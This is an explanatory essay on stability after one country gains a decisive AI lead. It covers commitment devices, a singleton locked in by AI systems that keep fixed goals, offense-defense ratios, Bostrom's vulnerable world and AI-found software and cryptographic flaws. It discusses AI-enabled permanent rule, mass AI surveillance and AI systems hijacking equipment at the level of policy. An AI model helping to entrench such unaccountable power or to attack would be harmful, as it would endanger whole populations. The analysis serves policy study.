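A country that promises restraint may not keep its promise after gaining a decisive lead in AI, for two reasons. The *power-shift problem*, a version of the commitment problem, is that penalties that matter to a country today may mean little to it once it has overwhelming power. The *type-shift problem* is that a country's intentions can change, because new leaders take office and power may corrupt the old ones.

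Paying a cost shows a leader's good intentions only if an aggressive leader would not pay it too. Patell and Guest find that this condition fails when the leader bears the cost whatever it does later. Suppose a preventive war would cost the leader 10, and an aggressive leader would gain 50 from dominating its rivals. A restrained leader would pay at most 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 60, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to gain 50. The aggressive leader will therefore match anything the restrained one is willing to pay, so the payment doesn't show which kind of leader made it. This rules out both *sunk costs*, which a state pays at once, and *installment costs*, which it pays later.

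A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the penalty is more than 50, even an aggressive leader does better by keeping its word, so rivals don't need to know which kind of leader they face. One version is *tying hands*, as when a government makes a public promise and would lose its reputation by breaking it. But the penalty may be too small, because voters may forgive a broken promise to an adversary and foreign states may no longer be able to punish the government.

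Laws that require a president to consult Congress before going to war could make it politically harder at home to start one, but they might not cover a first strike with AI-designed weapons. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and be over in hours.

The other version is a *reducible cost*, a deposit that a state makes in advance and recovers if it keeps its promise. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could destroy the chips, so to keep them it would have to capture them at the same moment as it struck. It is hard to know how much to deposit, because a stake that seems enormous today might be trivial to an economy that AI has transformed. Patell and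 Guest suggest depositing historical artifacts, which AI could not make more abundant.

*Foreclosure guarantees* would remove the leader's option to trample. The leader could build AI systems that lack the dangerous capabilities, or systems that refuse to use such capabilities even under orders. It could also build *active shields*, weapons that can fire only after their owner is attacked. A missile that disables itself in a rival's airspace would be simpler, because a missile's location is easier to establish than who started a war.

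| Measure | When the leader pays | What keeps it from trampling |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Forbearance |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Forbearance |
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | The penalty, if it exceeds the gain; otherwise forbearance |
| Reducible costs | Now, with a refund for keeping the promise | The lost refund, if it exceeds the gain; otherwise forbearance |
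| Foreclosure guarantees | When it gives up the option | Inability, while the safeguards hold |

All of these measures require continued enforcement. Someone has to hold the chips, and rivals have to check that the leader has no secret AI systems or unrestricted weapons. Built-in controls on chips might help, but the technology is immature. Even a restricted AI could make scientific discoveries that the leader then turned into weapons by other means. Each generation of AI would also have to pass its restrictions on to the next, which nobody knows how to ensure. A leader has most reason to accept such limits before it has the advantage, while its rivals can still threaten a damaging war.

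### Why uncertainty helps, and for how long

In Patell and Guest's model, a rival holds back from preventive war only if the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive is no greater than the rival's loss from the war divided by its loss from being trampled. If those losses are 20 and 100, the limit is 20%, and one change of government could raise the chance above it.

They also find, more hopefully, that uncertainty makes reassurance easier. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to trample them. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if so, a 50% chance that the United States will get it, for a combined chance of 25%. With the same limit of 20%, the United States only has to persuade the rival that the chance of abuse is no more than 80%. If the United States were certain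 to get the advantage, it would have to bring that figure down to 20%. Rivals who expect to catch up also need reassurance only until they do.

This helps more with getting through a dangerous transition than with judging a lasting end state. As a leader nears a decisive advantage, its rivals have less reason to doubt that one is possible. They then need much stronger guarantees, when the leader has less need for their cooperation.

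### A single ruler as an end state

If one power prevailed permanently, the result would be what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system.

Past attempts at permanent rule failed for reasons that AI might remove. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before foreign armies ended it. Other regimes changed when their rulers died, when new technology favored different values, or when their own soldiers turned against them. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a world government would have no foreign enemies, and that AI systems would not age and could replace disloyal soldiers and officials. They conclude that such an institution could keep pursuing its goals for millions of years or longer, provided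 that most of the strongest economies and armed forces backed its creation and made it able to resist attack.

The institution would begin by storing its goals in AI systems, with copies in many places. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption, a majority of three copies would be corrupted in about one in 3,400 cases, and a majority of five in about one in 100,000.

Copying protects stored information, but AI systems have to learn as they work, and learning may change their goals. The institution could reset them often, have other systems supervise them, and start fresh copies of the original to judge important cases. If the institution feared change enough, it could also ban research in philosophy and technology.

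The yearly risk of failure for such an institution might fall fast enough for it to last indefinitely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that it could first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to prepare for the next few centuries.

The argument depends on AI systems that reliably share the institution's goals, which nobody yet knows how to build. A dominant institution would have an easier version of the problem, since human-level systems would be enough and no competitor would be rushing it. It would also need to keep its dominance, if necessary by watching everyone else. Forethought estimates that computing power similar to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, having an AI watch each person around the clock would have cost nearly $90,000 per person a year, or about seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computing has fallen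 between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and much less surveillance might be enough.

The institution would not need the consent of the people it ruled. Strikes and mutinies have limited past rulers because governments needed workers and soldiers, but a ruler with loyal AI systems could do without both. Since the people could not gain by rebelling, whether they were treated well would depend on the ruler's restraint.

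Fearon argues against racing for godlike powers because no system of accountability would be secure enough to trust even one's own government with them. The citizens of the winning country would therefore be in the same position as foreigners.

The same technology could protect limits on the ruler. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution might resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorsed, such as democratic voting. If AI systems reliably enforced the results of votes, the public would no longer depend on the ruler's goodwill. But a ruler with complete control would not need to accept such limits, so other states and the ruler's own citizens would have to secure them while they still had something to bargain with.

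## How to tell whether attack or defense has the advantage

If no country's lead in AI is decisive, rivals will have to coexist. How safely they can do that depends partly on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether a country can protect itself without alarming its neighbors.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) observed that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. This problem is called the *security dilemma*. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy big enough to protect its imports, but the same navy could cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain objected that it could only be a weapon of attack. Each country would have had reason to feel threatened even if neither had wanted a war.

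The dilemma is worst for countries that can't survive a mistake. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait on its island until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and might have responded too late if it had waited, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbors' politics. In the earlier payoff table, Britain had a higher S (the sucker's payoff) than Austria. Such resilience makes trust less risky, unless it also gives the country a safe base from which to attack others.

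### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis sorted the possibilities by two questions: which side has the advantage, and whether outsiders can tell offensive arms from defensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms look alike** | Arms races and pressure to strike first; even peaceful states behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | A milder dilemma; peaceful states can usually find policies that suit them all. Most of history looks like this. |
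| **Arms can be told apart** | Peaceful states can arm without threatening anyone, and an aggressor's buildup gives warning, but aggression may still pay. | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, so buying them gives an aggressor away. |

According to Jervis, Europe in the early 1900s belonged in the safest of these worlds, but its leaders didn't know it. They had concluded from Bismarck's quick victories that attackers win, so their armies raced to mobilize in 1914. Trenches and machine guns then produced years of deadlock. Jervis wrote that if the generals had understood their weapons, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory. The navies, however, prepared to defend themselves in the same crisis, because everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal forts made it hopeless to attack a fleet in harbor.

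"Advantage" has two meanings here. The first is how much a country must spend on defense to offset a dollar spent on attack, which mostly affects arms races. Suppose 50 cents is enough, and one country adds $100 million of arms that could be used for either attack or defense. Its rival adds $50 million in reply, the first country answers with $25 million, and the race dies out after about $200 million in total. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20, each reply is bigger than the last and the race doesn't die out on its own.

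The other question is whether a country does better to strike first or to wait, given the forces it already has. This matters most in a crisis. Schelling's two rivals with 150 missiles each had a strong reason to shoot first, regardless of what new missiles cost. Later writers have mostly treated the first-strike advantage as a separate subject, but anyone assessing a new weapon should ask both questions.

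Nuclear deterrence reverses the usual meanings of offense and defense. Missile defenses for cities count as offensive because a country that no longer fears retaliation is free to attack. Jervis noted that some arms controllers therefore opposed missile defenses for cities but favored them for missile fields. Missile submarines count as defensive because they are poor at finding and sinking the other side's submarines.

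Most AI belongs in the row where offensive and defensive arms look alike. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of pattern recognition, which can help a network's defenders spot an intruder or help the intruder avoid notice. They add that the same AI system can favor attack in one field and defense in another. A rival who sees a large data center therefore learns little about what its owner intends, and much depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage in each field.

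### What the cost ratio measures

The usual way to put a number on the advantage comes from Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* They divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A ratio of 3:1 means that the attacker has to spend three times as much as the defender, so anything above 1:1 favors defense. (Some writers turn the ratio upside down, so it is worth checking which way a source has it.)

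The ratio between attack and defense depends on who is attacking whom, for what, and where. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct, illustrates this with three invented countries. Countryland, which lies on a plain, wants half the territory of mountainous Nationplace. The mountains make this difficult, so the ratio is 3:1 in the defender's favor. If Countryland wants all of Nationplace, the ratio drops to 1:1, because Nationplace has too few people to defend the whole country well. Against Stateground, which has a long exposed coast, the ratio is 1:2 in the attacker's favor. Improving its defenses a little could even leave Nationplace worse off, if that led Countryland to try to take the whole country instead of half.

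Skill changes the ratio too. According to a 2005 review, Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* argues that how armies use their forces in battle matters as much as their size or technological sophistication. Two countries with identical tanks can therefore face quite different ratios.

The ratio also leaves out each side's budget, so a ratio that favors defense makes an attack expensive for its result but doesn't rule it out. At 3:1 in the defender's favor, an attacker with five times the defender's money can still win, and will want to attack if the prize is worth more than the attack costs.

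### Two directions, many pairs

Rivals don't come labeled as attacker and defender, so each pair of countries has two balances. In the essay's example, it costs Countryland three times as much to attack as it costs Nationplace to defend. But Nationplace has built its forces for attack and Countryland is exposed, so if Nationplace attacks, the ratio is 1:6. Multiplying the two gives the *compound balance*:

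3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2, or 1:2.

Countryland has to outspend Nationplace threefold when it attacks and sixfold when it defends. It is bad at both but worse at defending. Nationplace is good at both but better at attacking. If they expect to fight, both would rather strike than wait, even though one of the two balances strongly favors defense. (The compound figure compares attacking with defending. It leaves out the option of staying at peace, which Countryland may well prefer to paying three times its rival's costs.)

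Suppose Countryland builds a wall that raises the 1:6 ratio to 1:1. The compound balance becomes 3/1 × 1/1, or 3:1, and both countries do better to stay behind their defenses.

Stateground has a secret stock of highly contagious biological weapons. It has never used them on Countryland because the disease would have spread back across the border, and Stateground can't afford the medical defenses to stop that. The wall now prevents that spread, so the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground becomes, say, 1:50. Peace between the two had been self-enforcing, since an attack would have hurt the attacker. Now it depends on Stateground's forbearance, even though Stateground's intentions haven't changed.

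The essay describes the whole system by the geometric mean of the two compound balances, √(3 × 0.02) ≈ 0.24, or roughly 1:4. The wall made one border safe but left the system as a whole favoring attack.

The essay leaves this averaging rule as an open question, and other rules give very different answers. An ordinary average of 3 and 0.02 is about 1.5, which favors defense. If the biological war counts nine times as heavily because it would kill more people, the geometric mean falls to about 1:30. If a single successful attack would end the arrangement for good, only the worst figure, 1:50, matters. This last rule is usually the right one for a lasting end state, because safety between most pairs can't make up for a catastrophe between one pair.

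Countryland's best move might have been to ally with Stateground, which would not have changed any ratio. According to the essay, people who want to speed up defensive technology give too little weight to options like this.

### More of the same technology can reverse the balance

Corsi and colleagues think attackers often have a built-in edge with AI, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than guarding against everything. But Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that the advantage can pass from the attacker to the defender when both sides invest more in the same technology.

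Their clearest example is the search for software flaws. Suppose a program contains N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the attacker can expect to end up with

A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. Say N is 10. If both sides find two flaws, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable ones. If both find five, the figure rises to 2.5. But if both find eight it falls back to 1.6, and if both find all ten the attacker has nothing. The two sides were evenly matched throughout.

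The ratio of the attacker's effort to the defender's follows the same pattern. To expect one usable flaw, the attacker needs about 1.1 times the defender's effort when the defender has found one flaw, only 0.4 times when the defender has found five, and 1.1 times again when the defender has found nine. Once the defender has found more than nine, no amount of effort is enough. Whether flaw-finding software favors attack or defense therefore depends on how much of it both sides will have.

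Ground wars can follow the same pattern. France's Maginot Line covered only part of its eastern border, partly because of the cost, and Germany went around it in 1940. A wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice a wall along half of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe also modeled a front with ten possible points of attack, where the attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through and only a limited number of troops fit at each point. With a limit of one unit per point, 1.2 units get through if each side has two units in total, but none get through if each side has five.

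Defense can win in the end only if the defender can cover every point of attack and full coverage of a point stops the attack there. Missile defense for a ship probably fails the second condition, because interceptors fired in great numbers would get in one another's way. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that gets past hits. Ten missiles then produce two hits on average and a hundred produce twenty, so hits increase even though the number of interceptors grows as fast as the number of missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe were far from certain, but they thought swarms of defensive drones might do better because drones can hover and coordinate.

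The software model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding, which the defender has to find faster than they appear. It also treats every flaw the defender finds as fixed. But it leaves out an advantage for the defender too, since two sides using similar tools will tend to find the same flaws.

The argument matters for AI because software is cheap to copy, so AI often raises effort on both sides without changing the kind of contest, which is the case the model covers. A defense that looks hopeless today could therefore hold in a world with far more AI. But effort may first pass through the middle of the range, where the attacker does best.

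### What the critics say

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether the balance between attack and defense can be measured or explains much. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones 2001) collects the criticisms. Stephen Van Evera's well-known definition of the balance includes technology, doctrine, geography, domestic politics and diplomacy. Critics replied that nobody could measure something so broad, and that it makes the theory's main prediction (war is more likely when conquest is easy) close to true by definition. Glaser and Kaufmann wrote their article partly to define the balance in a way that people could measure. Other critics objected that their definition mixed the balance up with power and skill, and ignored how each side's moves affect the other's.

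Scholars also disagree about whether technologies can be sorted into offensive and defensive kinds. Lieber (2000) challenged the conventional sorting in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, using the cases of railroads, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank and nuclear weapons. Lynn-Jones lists Fearon, Biddle and Lieber among the scholars who tested whether the offense-defense balance explains who wins battles or how often wars break out, and concluded that it doesn't.

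Lynn-Jones answered that there is no single balance to look for, because a pair of states, a region and the world each have their own, with different theories about what each one does. This is a sensible reply. It keeps the cost ratio as a way to study a particular attack by a particular opponent, but the broad claim that some eras are peaceful because defense is strong loses most of its support. That loss matters little to someone judging an AI agreement, who needs to know whether a given rival could disable a given power grid at a cost it would accept. A failure to predict the frequency of European wars has little bearing on that question.

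Some skeptics argue that the balance hardly ever changes. War deaths per capita show almost no long-term trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords to nuclear weapons. One suggested reason is that attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the territory it takes, and a hacker must keep their own computers secure, so a technology that helps one task and hurts the other leaves most actors about where they were.

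However, death rates are a poor measure of the balance, because they reflect what happened after both sides adjusted. If attack gets easier, states may spend more on defense, look for allies or give way in disputes, and the number of deaths may stay the same. The balance has also changed in the past. Castles favored defenders until cannons could knock them down. And the argument that attackers must also defend doesn't apply to a lone terrorist, who has no territory to hold. Explosives and rapid-fire guns have greatly increased the number of people one person can kill, whatever their effect on the balance between states. This is a serious problem for the end state in which nearly everyone has access to strong AI.

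A shift toward defense may not always help. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to keep the peace. As the advantage moves toward attack, their welfare falls and then partly recovers, so they do worst somewhere in the middle. If that is right, a technology that moves the advantage only partway toward defense could leave both states worse off.

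### A checklist for a new capability

The following questions cover most of what can go wrong in an assessment.

1. Who could use the capability against whom, and to achieve what? The list should include small groups and AI systems as well as states, and the larger aims an attacker might switch to.
2. What would a successful attack cost, and what would it cost to prevent, given the skill each side really has? Would the attacker think the prize was worth it?
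3. What are the answers when the two sides swap roles?
4. In a crisis, would either side do better to strike first with what it already has?
5. Could an outsider tell from what a country is building whether it plans to attack?
6. What happens if both sides have ten times as much of the technology? Can the defender cover every point of attack, and does covering a point really stop the attack?
7. Who can get hold of the capability, modify it and pass it on, and what safeguards would survive that? (Corsi and colleagues count access, adaptability, release methods and safeguards among their six factors, along with the system's raw abilities and the society around it.)
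8. Does the new defense remove something that was holding another party back, as the wall did for Stateground?

Real cases tend to produce conditional answers. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda assessed drones in Taiwan's defense against China by looking at cost, territorial goals, whether each side makes the best use of its options, and how forces fight. They found that drones can help Taiwan by raising an invader's losses and complicating its supply lines. This is a maintained advantage, in the terms used here, because Taiwan keeps it only if it buys drones cheaply, keeps factories running and changes its military doctrine.

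On this test, an arrangement is self-enforcing if every actor able to attack would end up worse off for doing so, even by attacking the most exposed point and without any special effort by the defenders. If that is true only while somebody keeps funding patches, patrols or vaccines, the arrangement is maintained. If even one actor could attack successfully and gain more than it lost, the arrangement depends on that actor choosing not to attack.

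People most often misread the test by calling a technology "defensive" and stopping there. Averages can also mislead. Nine pairs of rivals at 3:1 and one at 1:50 have a geometric mean of about 1.8:1, which looks safe even though one country faces the 1:50. People also tend to compare the attack a rival can make now with the defense a country hopes to have later, or to assume that the attacker won't change its aim when the defense improves.

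A long peace doesn't prove that defenses are strong either. Stateground had never attacked Countryland before the wall went up, and the number of attacks would still have been zero the day after it was finished.

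## Whether defenses can be built before the attacks come

Threats of punishment can restrain a government, which has cities and citizens to lose, but they do little against a person who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't mind dying. The world has survived such people mostly because one person couldn't kill very many others. Advanced AI could change that by giving a large number of people the skills of a weapons scientist or an expert hacker. Defenses against such attackers would have to work without deterrence and be ready before the first serious attempt.

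### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, Szilard would have had to explain why, and his explanation would have spread the idea. Governments could not have collected all the glass and batteries in the world. Millions of people would have been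 able to destroy a city, and some would have done it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features. Police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes. Countries cannot reliably solve global problems that involve their vital security interests. And human motives vary so much that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

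Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is moving in this direction and warned against relying too much on governance.

If the hypothesis is true, milder remedies would achieve little. Deterrence fails against the apocalyptic residual even when every attacker is certain to be caught. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization with some future weapon. If the number could be anywhere from one to 100,000, with each of the five tenfold steps equally likely, halving the number of attackers moves only 0.3 of a step (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3), so it prevents the catastrophe in about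 6% of cases.

Bostrom's general remedies are therefore much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings live, and officers would step in if someone seemed to be preparing an attack. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. A human-level AI watcher would become that cheap between about 2033 and 2058, by the Forethought estimates given earlier, if computing prices keep falling at past rates. Global governance has to accompany the policing because a pandemic could start in a single country that refused to monitor its citizens.

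Police would have to stop almost every attack. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which is over 8,000 people worldwide. If 8,000 people each made one attempt a year and a single success meant disaster, police would have to stop 99.9987% of the attempts to have a 90% chance of avoiding disaster that year.

A system like this would stop ordinary people from carrying out an attack, so their restraint would no longer be needed, but everyone would depend on the restraint of whoever ran it. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show a better way. Waiting to build it until a threat appears is also risky, because there might be only hours or days of warning. He suggests building the capacity in advance and mostly leaving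 it unused, though a future government would still be tempted to use it.

### Making attacks fail

The alternative to watching everyone is to make attacks fail. Bostrom proposed a version of this in 2002, called *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It can help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because a vaccine does more good if it exists before the disease does. Bostrom does not think this is enough by itself, since destruction might keep its advantage over protection however far technology advances.

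Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more hopeful. His *d/acc* (2025) argues for "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration", which means building tools that are more useful for protecting than for destroying, and that keep everyone safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He thinks central authorities are often the source of the danger, and points out that governments funded research on making viruses more dangerous, which may have caused the Covid pandemic. He also thinks a policy of only slowing technology down can't last forever, because whoever cheats most will get ahead.

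In principle, building defenses in advance removes the need for restraint on both sides. Would-be attackers don't have to hold back, because their attacks will fail, and no ruler needs the power to watch everyone. But the program has to succeed against every cheap weapon of mass destruction that technology makes possible, because a single failure would prove Bostrom right.

Buterin, the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration, found especially compelling the objection that superintelligence might arrive in six years while defenses might take fifty. He responded with two measures that rely on law and central control more than his other ideas do. Owners could be legally liable if an AI hijacked their equipment to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that were too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year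 or two at a critical moment.

### Software as a test case

Software security gives the best evidence so far about whether defenders can stay ahead. Before 2026, experts disagreed about how AI would affect it. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers need only one success, but defenders design the networks and can see what happens inside them. He concluded that no single answer covers all of these arguments.

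In *Tipping the Scales*, Withers (2025) warned that defense could be costly because the strongest AI capabilities take a lot of computing to run. If a thorough search of one program costs $1,000, a company with 10,000 programs must spend $10 million to check them all, while an attacker can pick ten and spend $10,000. But many companies use the same open-source code, so they can share the cost of checking it.

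The question became urgent on April 7, 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic did not release it to the public but gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could use the model before attackers had anything like it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the project as a differential access program.

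Outside reviewers agreed that the model was an advance but disagreed about how dangerous it was. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found the biggest improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. The reporter Tom Quinn noted that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the most useful review, separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, or turning it into a working attack. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months). Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the whole attack in one of the UK institute's simulations, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

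The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organizations tracked by Epoch AI, the number of recorded high- or critical-severity flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, so much of the increase may have come from searching harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

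### Finding, fixing and installing

A flaw stops being dangerous only after someone finds it, someone writes a fix, and the people who run the software install it. Suppose defenders find 90% of the flaws in a program, fix half of those, and get each fix onto 80% of computers. The average computer is then protected against 36% of the flaws (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8). Finding every flaw would raise this only to 40%, but fixing every flaw found would double it to 72%. The scaling argument in the last section was based on the assumption that flaws get fixed once they are found.

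AI has greatly sped up the search for flaws in open-source software, but fixing them remains slow. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 possible flaws after six months, but people had managed to review only about 6,000. At that pace, reviewing the other 23,000 would take nearly two more years, even if the models found nothing new. By early November, the company's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, compared with another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

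The underlying count comes from VulnCheck, a security firm that was critical of the project. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that the ledger had grown by nearly 12,000 findings since September but by only 15 fixes. Maintainers also have to deal with incorrect reports. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service.

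These figures probably make fixing look slower than it is, because the ledger covers only open-source projects (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). If Microsoft or Cisco used Mythos to find flaws in its own products and fixed them quietly, the fixes would not appear there. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). A rich company with its own programmers can apparently keep up much better than a few volunteers can.

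None of these numbers measures how many computers have installed the fixes. Prompt installation matters more as AI gets better at exploitation, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the fix changed. Suppose a hospital installs each update 30 days after its release. If attackers need 20 days to turn a published fix into a working attack, the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts their time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29. The jump Epoch AI measured was in exploitation, so it does the most harm where installation is slow.

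Attackers have not yet overwhelmed defenders. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that over 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November, and VulnCheck found that the share exploited had stayed near 1.4%. But because the total more than doubled, the number of exploited flaws did too, from under 700 to about 1,400. In August, a VulnCheck researcher had told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that this number was not growing. Either the increase came later in the year or the two figures were counted differently.

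Restricted access may also help explain the calm. Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use on June 9, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with another program to create three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Most attackers therefore still couldn't freely use the strongest models. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in real attacks, so there is little reason to think they would ignore better tools.

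Meanwhile, companies keep adding software that needs defending. Matthews (2026) reported in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that researchers had found dozens of flaws in software built around a standard for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. Many of the flaws they had disclosed privately were still unfixed in late November.

### When two laboratories make the same discovery

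On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and involved algorithms in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

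The companies faced a dilemma close to Szilard's. They had to warn people without showing them how to carry out the attack, and confirmation from an outside agency made the warning believable. But separate discovery also suggests that secrecy won't last. If five other developers each have a 30% chance per year of finding the weakness, the chance that none of them does is about 17% over one year (0.7⁵) and 3% over two.

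The statement leaves out how far the two discoveries overlap, which would be worth knowing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method works for flaws. If two laboratories find ten flaws each and eight are the same, there are probably about 12 or 13 in total (10 × 10 / 8), and the laboratories already know nearly all of them. If only one is the same, there are probably about 100, and they know 19. Once the known flaws were fixed, a third laboratory would have almost none left to find in the first case and about 80 in the second. Similar AI models will tend to search in the same places, though, so the method may underestimate the total.

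The defenders had a great advantage here because a replacement already existed. Governments and cryptographers had prepared new standards to resist future quantum computers, and according to the joint statement, the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards. This is differential technological development working as intended, even though the threat was not the one people had prepared for. The remaining task is to install the new standards everywhere. Both companies moved up their own switch to the first half of 2027.

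Until others have switched too, their safety depends partly on the people who know about the weaknesses choosing not to exploit them. Switching also can't protect encrypted messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded, if the weaknesses allow someone to read them.

### Biology

Defenders can fix a program once and copy the fix a billion times. They can't do that with human bodies or buildings, which is one reason people worry more about biological attacks than cyberattacks. But biological defenses come in layers, so no single layer has to be perfect.

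Buterin illustrates this with a story set in 2042. Monitoring of wastewater and social media has already stopped two potential pandemics. When a third disease appears, within a day pocket testers can detect it, and clinics expect to have a vaccine within weeks. Most people simply rely on filtered air. The disease disappears after about 60% of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay home when infected.

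Rough arithmetic shows how combining air cleaning with personal precautions could work. A disease spreads if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Suppose that number is 3 without precautions, and air cleaning halves it to 1.5. If 60% of people then take precautions that prevent 80% of the remaining infections among them, it falls to about 0.8 (1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8)), and the outbreak shrinks. The same measures would fail against a disease that starts at 8, because each infected person would still infect about two others.

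Early detection gives people more time to respond. If cases double every three days, finding an outbreak 15 days sooner means finding it with one thirty-second as many cases. Health workers can then sometimes trace a few dozen people instead of closing a city. Vaccines give stronger protection, but they usually can't be developed until someone has identified the disease, whereas clean air and good masks work against many diseases that nobody has seen before.

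Defense may still cost far more than attack. The attacker chooses when and where to strike and with which disease, while defenders have to protect billions of people all the time. Suppose an attack costs $1 million and protective equipment costs $10 for each of 8 billion people. Defense then costs $80 billion, or 80,000 times as much. Better technology might narrow the gap, but equipment for everyone will probably never be as cheap as a single attack. According to *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also thinks attack has the advantage, though he finds it conceivable that technology could shift the balance toward defense.

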